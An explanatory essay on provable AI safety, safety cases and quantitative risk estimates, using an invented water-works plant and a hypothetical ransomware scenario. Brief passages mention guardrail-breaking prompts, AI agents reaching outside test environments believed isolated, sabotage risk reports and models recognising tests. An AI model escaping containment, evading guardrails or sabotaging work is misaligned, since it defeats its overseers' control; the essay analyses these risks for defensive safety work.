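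In other systems, small differences grow. If cases of a disease double every three days, one unnoticed case becomes about 1,000 in a month. A model that allows for either no cases or one case today can't rule out a large outbreak. Supporters accept this limit and recommend their methods for systems in which such growth doesn't dominate. The limit doesn't make the approach useless, but it excludes some of the disasters people most want to prevent.

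### Harm is hard to define

Suppose the specification for the water works limits only the chlorine in the water sent to the town. An AI system could add too much chlorine, notice the mistake and empty the tank into a river. The town would be safe and the specification satisfied, but the fish might die. The engineers could add a rule about the river, but might then discover they had forgotten the workers who clean the tank.

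The same problem occurs in software, where people can know every instruction. A programmer might prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. Proving that the program never triggers an unknown fault in somebody else's database is much harder, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger one. The proof would need a model of every database the program could reach.

*Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists projects that could test the approach, including a mechanical lock that nobody can pick. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would attempt the lock or that it would fail. A supporter accepted, staking $1,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. The supporter wins if experts have tried and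 failed to pick such a lock by the end of 2027.

The bet also led to a discussion of what "picking" means. A purpose-built device might open the lock in a way nobody would normally call picking. A robot arm that takes the key from the owner's pocket presumably wouldn't count as picking, but it would still let the burglar in. If picking a lock is this hard to define, harm to society will be far harder. Another commenter on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* recalled that cryptographers took decades to settle the definitions of much simpler ideas.

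Hatfield-Dodds argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its social setting. He suggests trying to write a world model and specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. A list of forbidden organisms wouldn't be enough, because the same experiment could help develop a vaccine in one laboratory and a weapon in another.

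Supporters reply that they can specify a few conditions that a particular system must avoid, without defining harm in general. People can also inspect a written specification, unlike the values that a language model picks up in training. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that people can judge the specification and leave the proof to a machine, which would let them oversee AI systems too complex for them to follow.

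This is an advantage, but a reader can judge what a specification contains much more easily than what it omits. The rule about chlorine, for example, is short and clear, but it doesn't mention the river. Specifications seem most trustworthy for systems that can affect only a few things, because there is less to leave out.

### Every safety method makes assumptions

Supporters also point out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that at least theirs are explicit. People can only monitor an assumption they have noticed. A plant that assumes its tank loses at least 5% of its chlorine every hour, for example, can monitor whether that stays true.

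But different methods make different assumptions. Suppose the engineers don't know that a faulty valve leaks 0.15 mg of chlorine per litre into the tank every hour. The proof would still put the ceiling at 2.1 mg, although the level could approach 0.255 / 0.05 = 5.1 mg. A test in the real tank would include the leak, and the readings would soon look wrong. A summer test, though, might miss a problem that occurs only in cold water, while a proof could cover all temperatures.

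A test assumes that future conditions will resemble those of the test, and a proof assumes that it omits nothing important. The plant should use both, because a mistake that invalidates one may not invalidate the other. All methods rely on assumptions, which is a good reason to include proofs among a system's defences, but it doesn't show that a proof deserves more trust than a test.

A runtime monitor is there to check the assumptions behind a safety guarantee. Some critics misunderstand this and say that a real guarantee would make the monitor pointless. The mistake is easy to make because "guaranteed safe AI" sounds unconditional. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* more modestly describes security as a stack of Swiss cheese that still has holes even after formal methods have made one layer solid.

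### Will AI help arrive in time?

Building detailed models by hand would take too long for most of the proposed uses, so supporters expect AI systems to do much of the work. Critics reply that experts have already spent millions of hours on physics and biology without producing models of the required quality. If only a superhuman AI system could build such models, the safety method would not be available until after the danger it was meant to address had appeared.

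AI systems have improved quickly at writing proofs about software. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that the success rate for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems asked to write programs that pass formal verification succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team is using the approach to build a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

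These results weaken the objection for software, but they provide little evidence about physical models. An AI system might take only an afternoon to propose a good equation for chlorine decay, but someone would still have to measure the decay in cold water. Experiments on people or ecosystems can take years. ARIA's decision to cancel its second round of physical applications also suggests that progress on proofs won't automatically lead to progress on models of the physical world.

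Supporters also limit the approach to AI systems that can't discover new laws of physics just by thinking. A system that could might find a way to affect the world that the models leave out. So there may be only a limited period, of unknown length, when AI can help build the models but can't yet find such gaps in them.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser's design doesn't help if the machine in the laboratory differs from that design. The manufacturer might have made a mistake, or someone might have added a hidden circuit. Checking every transistor would be impractical and could destroy the machine. The problem is worse for an online chatbot, because its users can't inspect the computer it runs on at all.

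Cryptography can solve part of this problem. A program's hash is a short string calculated from its code, and any change to the code almost certainly produces a different string. A secure chip can calculate the hash of the program it is running and sign the result with a secret key. A remote user can then compare the signed hash with the one named in the proof. In principle, a company can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its system has a property without revealing the system's details.

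This moves the trust to the chip and its manufacturer, so someone still has to inspect the chips and the factory. A correct hash also doesn't show that a sensor is accurate or that a pump hasn't worn out.

For simple equipment, testing the property may be easier than confirming that the machine matches its design. Engineers at the water works can run the pump at full speed for an hour and measure how much chlorine comes out, rather than compare every part with a drawing. This test would detect most manufacturing faults but not a hidden mode that someone could activate later, so equipment that an attacker might want to alter would still need seals and regular inspections. A proof about a physical system is therefore much harder for outsiders to check than an ordinary mathematical proof.

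### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some theorems seem to show that safety proofs are impossible in principle. The best known is Rice's theorem, which shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether the program has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever open a certain valve. If one could, then for any program we could write a second program that simulates the first and opens the valve if the simulation finishes. The checker's answer about the second program would tell us whether the first ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

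*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this reasoning to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant. One program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. It is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not proved. A gatekeeper that watches the program will eventually catch it if it opens the safe, but watching cannot show that it never will. The gatekeeper can determine whether a program opens the safe within a set time limit, but for some programs this takes almost as long as the limit itself. Such difficulties came from programs designed to cause them and were not typical in simulations with 2.2 million random programs.

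*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. No algorithm can block every program with a dangerous behaviour while allowing every program without it, and no finite list of forbidden programs can include all the dangerous ones. But a gatekeeper can still block every dangerous program if it also rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle likewise concludes that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program.

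Engineers can also design a system so that the hard question doesn't arise. At the water works, every request from the AI system could pass through a short program that reduces any dose above 0.105 mg to 0.105 mg. If no request arrives within a minute, the program uses the backup's dose of 0.06 mg. Engineers can then easily prove that the dose never exceeds 0.105 mg, even if the AI system spends all day searching for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as seL4.

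A more recent theorem, from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), has received wide attention. It applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable requests to an AI system. According to NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, it implies that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

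The proof in the 2025 version of Vassilev's paper concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". For a large enough n, such statements are true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts, but no reliable checker can prove any of them. Suppose n is a million and a reliable checker could prove one. A program of perhaps 10,000 bits could then try every prompt and every proof until the checker accepted a proof, and output the prompt it was about. This contradicts the proven statement that every program that outputs that prompt is longer than a million bits.

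This shows that a checker can't prove every truth about prompts. But the truth it can't prove is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would block it. The theorem would apply even to a filter that blocked every harmful prompt by accepting only ten harmless questions. So the argument doesn't seem to show that every set of guardrails lets some harmful prompt through.

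Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, found that some impossibility theorems about AI are too specific or depend on hidden assumptions that limit their use. They also concluded that logical limits rule out 100% guarantees of security. That conclusion is reasonable for a general-purpose system exposed to every possible attack, but one can still prove that a short program limits the dose a pump delivers, provided that the computer and the pump work as described.

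Vassilev's advice is sensible even if his theorem shows less than the headlines suggest. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that he recommends constantly searching for prompts that get past the guardrails, updating the guardrails to block them, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He hopes to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This is a realistic aim for a chatbot that accepts any text, since nobody has a proof that its guardrails work.

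## How much should doubt about the assumptions add to the stated risk?

A certificate's limit on risk holds only if its assumptions are true and its reasoning is correct. Anyone who thinks the certificate may contain a mistake should therefore estimate a higher risk than the stated one. When the stated risk is very small, almost all the real risk can come from the possibility of a mistake.

### The flawed-argument formula

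Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the probability of harm into two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

A safety report usually gives only the probability of harm if its argument is sound. Suppose a certificate puts the risk of an overdose at the water works in the coming year at 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, which brings the total risk to about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the certified figure.

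Lowering the certified figure to 10⁻¹² would leave the total risk at 10⁻⁵. The plant could reduce the total only by making a flaw less likely or less dangerous. But if the certified risk were 1 in 100, the same doubt would hardly matter, because it would add only a thousandth of that figure.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. At the water works, a theory error might be misunderstanding how chlorine breaks down, a model error might be leaving out a leaking valve, and a calculation error might be mixing up units. A proof checker removes most calculation errors but can't detect errors in the theory or the model.

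### How often are careful arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide to how often scientific papers are seriously flawed. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that a mistake can kill.

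These figures make it hard to believe that a long argument about a physical system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. None of them comes from safety certificates, though, and a machine-checked proof should contain fewer errors than a drug chart.

Small doubts about the steps of a safety argument add up quickly. A safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

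The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the mistake. Their new limit was even lower, at 10⁻¹² per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody could be confident enough in the accepted theory to bet on it at those odds, even if the calculation from it is fair.

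### What if the argument is flawed?

The hardest number to estimate is the probability of harm if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it was for the LHC. It is easier to estimate for an ordinary plant, because its operators can ask how risky they would think the plant was without the proof.

The ten years without an overdose at the water works support an upper limit of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about a 26% chance of an overdose in a year. If the proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and we use that 26% as the risk in that case, the doubt adds about 2.6 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. The certified figure was about 0.9 in 10,000, so the total is roughly four times that.

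The test record therefore makes it less worrying that the proof could fail, but it is no evidence against a flaw that matters only in conditions the plant hasn't yet experienced.

Certificates that rely on the same argument share its flaws. If a thousand plants relied on the same proof, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance that it was wrong for all of them. If it was wrong, around 260 of them might have an overdose in the same year. An insurer or a national regulator would have to prepare for that possibility even if each plant's own risk looked acceptable.

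### Objections to adding doubt

Doubt about the assumptions should raise a risk estimate of one in a billion, because there is almost no room below it and nearly any other value would raise the average. The objection that a mistake could just as easily make the true risk lower is a good one when the estimate is 50%, since there is as much room below it as above.

Another objection is that nobody can measure the chance of a hidden flaw. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement. The engineers who worried about the Space Shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either. Leaving the doubt out of the calculation treats the chance of a flaw as zero, which we know is wrong.

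The formula also covers doubt about whether to use it. Ord and colleagues consider a report that states a risk of 10⁻⁹, which their method raises to 10⁻⁶. Even with a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report should be taken at face value, the overall estimate would be about 10⁻⁷, still a hundred times the report's figure.

### When the model stops being true

A flaw can be present from the beginning, like a pump that was always larger than its label claimed. A model can also be accurate at first and become wrong later, for example when the pump wears out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple allowance for errors that can arise at each step. If a system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, we should have at least

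(1 − ε)ⁿ

confidence that it will meet the specification in the real world.

Suppose the model of the water works has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming wrong in any hour. The middle column below shows the formula's results. The last column assumes that the water works also has a runtime monitor, which detects 99 out of 100 such errors and switches to a safe backup in time.

| Horizon | Confidence without a monitor | Confidence with a monitor |
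|---|---|---|
| One day | 99.8% | 99.998% |
| One week | 98.3% | 99.98% |
| 30 days | 93.1% | 99.93% |
| One year | 42% | 99.1% |

A proof that is valid in the model for a whole year therefore supports only 42% confidence about the year if nobody checks the model. The other 58% is not the chance of an overdose, because the formula counts every model error as a failure and many errors would do no harm.

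Shorter certificates help only if someone checks the assumptions before each renewal. A plant that automatically renewed a one-day certificate 365 times would end the year with the same 42%. When the assumptions are checked, a short horizon limits how long an error can go unnoticed. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to adjust confidence in a safety argument while the system is running.

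Neither measure helps much with an original flaw that the monitor can't detect. If the sensor has always read too low, the monitor will accept the same wrong reading every morning. The plant's risk estimate needs to allow for initial doubt about flaws in the argument and hourly doubt about changes in the world.

The certified limit is demanding. To support a yearly risk of 9 in 100,000 without a monitor, and without assuming that some model errors are harmless, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁸ per hour. The engineers would need as much confidence in the model as they wanted in the dosing system.

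### How engineers' risk figures have fared

Some of the best-known risk figures in engineering were wrong because of an assumption outside the calculation. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the probability of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68.

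The managers had treated earlier successes as evidence of a safety margin. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on previous flights but had burned through only a third of a seal's radius, which officials called a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to burn at all. The damage showed that nobody understood how the seals behaved, so nobody could infer from it how much worse the damage might get in cold weather.

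The US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2011, the world's nuclear power plants had operated for around 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted at least partly, counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima. That is one per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the estimated rate. The comparison is rough because the study examined two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design.

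The assumptions that failed in these accidents were about human behavior and shared causes of failure. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled backup power for several reactors, so failures that might have looked independent happened together. In 1978, reviewers for the US nuclear regulator could not tell whether the study's estimates were too high or too low, but they concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in them.

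Boeing misclassified a hazard on the 737 MAX. Software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic". Aviation guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours but a catastrophic one only once in a billion, so the classification allowed the failure to be ten thousand times more frequent.

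Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unintended nose-down movement. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement, but not the sensor fault that could cause it or the several other warnings that the fault set off. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Precise figures for the sensor's failure rate would not have revealed the mistake about the pilots.

Physicists have made similar mistakes. American weapon designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. As Ord and colleagues recount, it reached 15 megatons because the model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The designers understood the relevant theory and knew how high the stakes were.

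We can't use these cases to calculate a standard correction for every risk figure, because they are famous for what went wrong, and many other estimates may have been accurate or too cautious. But these cases suggest where to look for flaws, particularly in assumptions about how people will react and whether safeguards can fail together. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from test environments that their developers had believed were isolated, so any risk estimate that assumed this isolation relied on a false assumption.

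### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Since any part of it may be wrong, engineers have tried to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess a safety case by checking its logic, estimating the probability that it is right, looking for reasons to doubt it, and examining the risks that remain.

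*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach, Assurance 2.0, to an argument about cyberattacks. One part of the argument is the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five more, and shutting the system down within one more.

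The claim depended on seven judgements about the evidence and the conditions under which it applied. Barrett and colleagues gave these judgements illustrative probabilities of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gave 17% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method is to add up the probabilities that each judgement is wrong. These came to 150%, which left no confidence in the claim.

For 95% confidence in the claim, each of the seven judgements would need a probability of about 99.3%. With 100 equally important judgements, each would need 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about future events. Even 95% confidence would leave a 1 in 20 chance that the claim was wrong, far too high for an argument meant to rule out a catastrophe.

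One proposal for making the individual judgements easier to reproduce is a version of the Delphi method in which language models act as the experts, making estimates and revising them after reading one another's reasons. An outsider could then repeat the process, but the models might repeat the same mistake, and language models have tended to be overconfident even when predicting their own success.

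### What critics say about these numbers

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods. For each of nine methods, they found examples with implausible results. The published papers on two others had no worked example for them to test. Only two of the twelve came with any empirical assessment, one an experiment with 31 students and the other a survey of 21 safety experts.

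A common fault was that a method could hide missing evidence. Suppose a safety case covers 21 hazards, and the engineers have 99% confidence that they have dealt with each of 20 but no evidence about the last. A simple average still gives 94% confidence, even though the last hazard might be the one that kills people. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

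*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that three methods of calculating confidence would take 13, 14 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 parts. The estimate uses an assumed, not measured, average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence. Even if the real figure were several times higher, the effort would be small for a powerful AI system, so the time required is a less serious problem than whether the result means anything.

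Multiplying confidence has the odd effect of penalising careful arguments. If an engineer breaks one vague claim into ten precise ones, each new claim brings some doubt, so the calculated confidence may fall even though the argument has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby had recommended this calculation themselves, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend it for general use. They now choose a rule according to how the supporting claims relate to one another:

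| Relationship between the claims | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All the steps must succeed | Multiply the confidences | Detecting an attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the AI system |
| Each claim covers a different hazard | Average them, weighted by risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% |
| Independent claims support the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 95% and 90% give 99.5% |
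| The claims may have the same weaknesses | Use the highest confidence | 95% and 90% give 95% |

Bloomfield and Rushby say the new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound, so a hazard with no evidence should stop the process before anyone takes an average. The weighted average alone would not reveal the missing evidence. If confidence about the third hazard in the table fell from 80% to zero, the total would drop only from 90.5% to 82.5%.

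They still use the numbers to supplement logical checks and a search for objections, which seems right. The calculation can show engineers which doubt matters most, so that they can work on it, but the final percentage is no more reliable than the personal judgements that go into it.

### Can independent arguments be multiplied?

If two arguments each support the same limit on risk, the risk can exceed that limit only if both are wrong. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the first example, where a flaw led to a 1 in 100 risk of harm, adding a second argument would reduce the total risk from about 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

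Without independence, the correct calculation is

P(both flawed) = P(first flawed) × P(second flawed | first flawed).

If the second argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed when the first is, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The total risk is then about 10⁻⁶, nearly a hundred times higher than if the flaws were independent. If the arguments are always flawed together, the second one doesn't reduce the risk, which stays at 10⁻⁵.

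Independence also has a large effect when confidence is low. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which two claims each provide 49% confidence in the same conclusion. If the claims are independent, together they provide 74%. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much the doubts they remove overlap.

Bloomfield and Rushby's way of allowing for doubt about independence seems too harsh. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby are only 90% sure that the methods are independent and adequate, so they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. But testing alone gave 95%, and adding a second piece of evidence that agrees with it shouldn't make us less confident. If we are 90% sure of the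 99.5% figure and otherwise fall back on 95%, the result is about 99%.

How independent two arguments are depends on whether they share premises. If a proof about the tank at the water works and a test of its water both rely on the same chlorine sensor, one bad calibration could invalidate both. A chemist who measures the water with different equipment would provide more independent evidence than a second mathematician who checks the proof.

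*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) likewise recommends combining alternative arguments so that the conclusion relies on fewer assumptions. In the LHC safety analysis, for example, the first argument was that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge quickly, which they would have to do to be dangerous. If they could, similar holes made by cosmic rays should have destroyed certain dense stars long ago, but astronomers can still see those stars. The last argument depends on observations that the first doesn't need, so the same mistake is less likely to invalidate both.

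Ord and colleagues also recommend having a separate team look for flaws, having other people repeat the calculations, and testing the model's predictions about smaller, more common accidents. At the water works, an outside engineer could look for a way for chlorine in the tank to exceed 4 mg while the plant's engineers defended the proof. If she found that a worn valve could add chlorine without the pump, the plant's engineers could replace the valve or include it in the model.

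## What risk figures and certificates are in use now?

The risk figures for the water works are invented, but researchers have begun to produce real ones for AI models. Much of this work concerns misuse, such as criminals planning a cyberattack with a language model's help. It relies on probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident or attack into steps and estimates the probability of each. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large-scale use of the method. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, warn that the method assumes engineers can identify most of the ways a system might fail. Identifying them is much harder for a general-purpose AI system than for a reactor.

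### From a scenario to a risk figure

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI set out six steps for calculating how much risk a language model adds. The first is to choose scenarios. Standard lists of attackers, targets and types of cyberattack give 560 combinations, so the researchers keep those that seem most important, based on past attacks and expert advice. SaferAI's companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models nine scenarios, which the team refined with four cybersecurity experts.

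In an invented example, gangs attack a region's hospitals with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The second step splits this scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Five gangs making four attempts each would make 20 attempts a year.

To succeed, a gang has to break into a hospital's network, spread through it, lock the files and get paid. It can break in by deceiving an employee, which works 25% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If it tries both, and the two are independent, it gets in with a probability of 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.40. Say that gangs that reach the three later stages succeed at them 25%, 50% and 40% of the time. The whole attack then has a success probability of

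0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.02.

The third step is to calculate the baseline, the risk without AI. Here it is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 successful attacks a year, or one every two and a half years. At $5 million each, they would cost an average of $2 million a year.

The next two steps connect an AI model's abilities to the risk. The researchers choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, that resembles one stage of the attack. They ask experts to imagine an AI model that can solve the tasks up to a certain difficulty and estimate how often a gang using it would succeed at that stage. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. They do this for about five levels of difficulty, so the team can later use a new model's benchmark results to estimate its risk.

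The experts might estimate that a model would raise the success rate for deceiving employees from 25% to 37.5%, and for spreading through the network from 25% to 30%. The gang would then break in on 50% of its attempts, and the whole attack would succeed with a probability of 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.03. The model would therefore multiply the success rate by 1.5 and add 0.2 successful attacks a year. If it also led the gangs to make 30 attempts a year instead of 20, the total would be 0.9 successful attacks a year, more than twice the baseline. This is why Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attempts separately.

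The last step is to account for uncertainty. The experts might consider any multiplier from 0.8 to 3 plausible. The multiplier could be below 1 because gangs that trust bad advice from an AI model may fail more often. Over this range, the effect of AI runs from preventing 0.08 attacks a year to adding 0.8, which is four times the best guess.

The researchers use a Monte Carlo simulation, which works like the simulator of the water works but draws its random values from distributions based on the experts' answers. If 0.8 and 3 are the outer limits and 1.5 is the most likely value, the type of distribution that Murray and colleagues use for such quantities has an average of

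(0.8 + 4 × 1.5 + 3) / 6 ≈ 1.63.

AI would then add about 0.25 attacks a year on average. This is more than the best guess of 0.2 because the range extends further above 1.5 than below it. In about 4% of the simulated cases, AI would reduce the number of attacks.

### How reliable are these figures?

A simulation shows how the experts' uncertainty affects the result, but it can't show whether the experts are right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that a recent, well-publicised failure may lead an expert to overestimate the chance of another. Experts may also disagree, and averaging their estimates can hide this. If one is sure that AI leaves the hospital risk at 0.4 attacks a year, and another is sure that it triples the risk to 1.2, weighting them equally gives an average of 0.8, which neither believes, so a regulator would learn more from seeing both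 estimates.

Murray and colleagues tested their review process by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch a badly wrong figure, but the test involved one person and three figures, and it compared his opinion with the researchers' estimates rather than with actual attacks.

Expert estimates are also slow to produce. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant type of attack. The researchers therefore tried having a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. Its estimates of AI's effect changed little when they replaced one benchmark with another that tested similar abilities. But the five simulated experts may all make the same mistake, like the language models in the Delphi proposal described earlier.

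For simplicity, the calculation also leaves out any routes of attack that Murray and colleagues haven't listed. They acknowledge that the method probably underestimates the total risk when a few events cause most of the damage. In the hospital example, if one successful attack in 100 costs $2 billion and the rest cost $5 million each, the average cost is about $25 million, five times the figure used above. The team recommends modelling such extreme losses separately.

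Actual attacks could eventually show whether a risk model is wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts ten times as much damage as before. If yearly losses don't visibly change, someone should review the model. Smaller effects are much harder to check. Over ten years, the hospitals should expect four successful attacks without AI and six with it. But even if AI had no effect, they would have a 21% chance of six or more. The AI models in use would also have changed many times by then.

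### Using bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a less precise method that covers a wider range of harms. Assessors start with the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and permissions let it do, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than with a list of attacks. They consider how each could lead to harm, whether because the system is good at something or bad at it. They then trace possible paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

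For the likelihood of a harmful scenario, the method suggests the formula

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

If these probabilities are 90%, 10% and 1%, the result is 0.09%, or 9 in 10,000. The assessor would place the scenario in a wide probability band rather than report this exact figure. A ten-level scale then combines likelihood with severity. An accident such as an overdose at the water works would need a different formula, because it can happen without anyone misusing the system.

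Bands are a more honest way to present rough guesses, but they can hide changes that matter. If a band ran from 0.1 to 1 attack a year and AI raised the hospital risk from 0.4 to 0.6, the risk would stay in the same band, even though a hospital manager would probably want to know about a 50% increase.

### What developers publish

AI developers usually describe the overall risk from their models in words. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concludes that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". A system card is a document that describes a new model and its test results. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, Anthropic (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks from deployment "remain low given our current mitigations".

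These conclusions contain some of what a certificate needs. The sabotage report defines the harm and excludes deliberate misuse by people, and the system card makes its conclusion depend on current safeguards. But neither gives a probability, a time horizon or a confidence level. Readers can't tell what probability Anthropic would accept as "very low". If it is 1 in 1,000 per model, ten such models could carry a combined risk of up to 1%. If it is one in a million, the combined risk is at most 1 in 100,000.

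Some of the conclusions also depend on comparisons with earlier models. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because its capabilities did not exceed those of Claude Mythos Preview. In its *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic similarly reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose "very low alignment risk", and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

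This shortcut is reasonable if the earlier assessment was right and people use the new model in similar ways. If the earlier assessment contained a mistake, the new one repeats it. A less capable model can also be more dangerous if it is more inclined to do harm, so the evidence about its behaviour has to be good. The critique of the Opus 4.8 card questions whether some of the tests of behaviour measured what they were meant to measure. It points out that a model may recognise a test and that Anthropic relied on similar AI models as judges. It argues that the card is in places more reassuring than the evidence justifies, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

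Anthropic reached these conclusions about its own models, and other developers also assess their own. A British House of Commons committee that investigated AI safety in 2026 found that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

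### Aviation and industrial equipment

However good a safety case is, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, the federal regulator set the limit mentioned earlier, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels. The limits depend on whether the equipment works continuously or only in an emergency:

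| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, if it works continuously | Probability of failure when needed, if it is rarely used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
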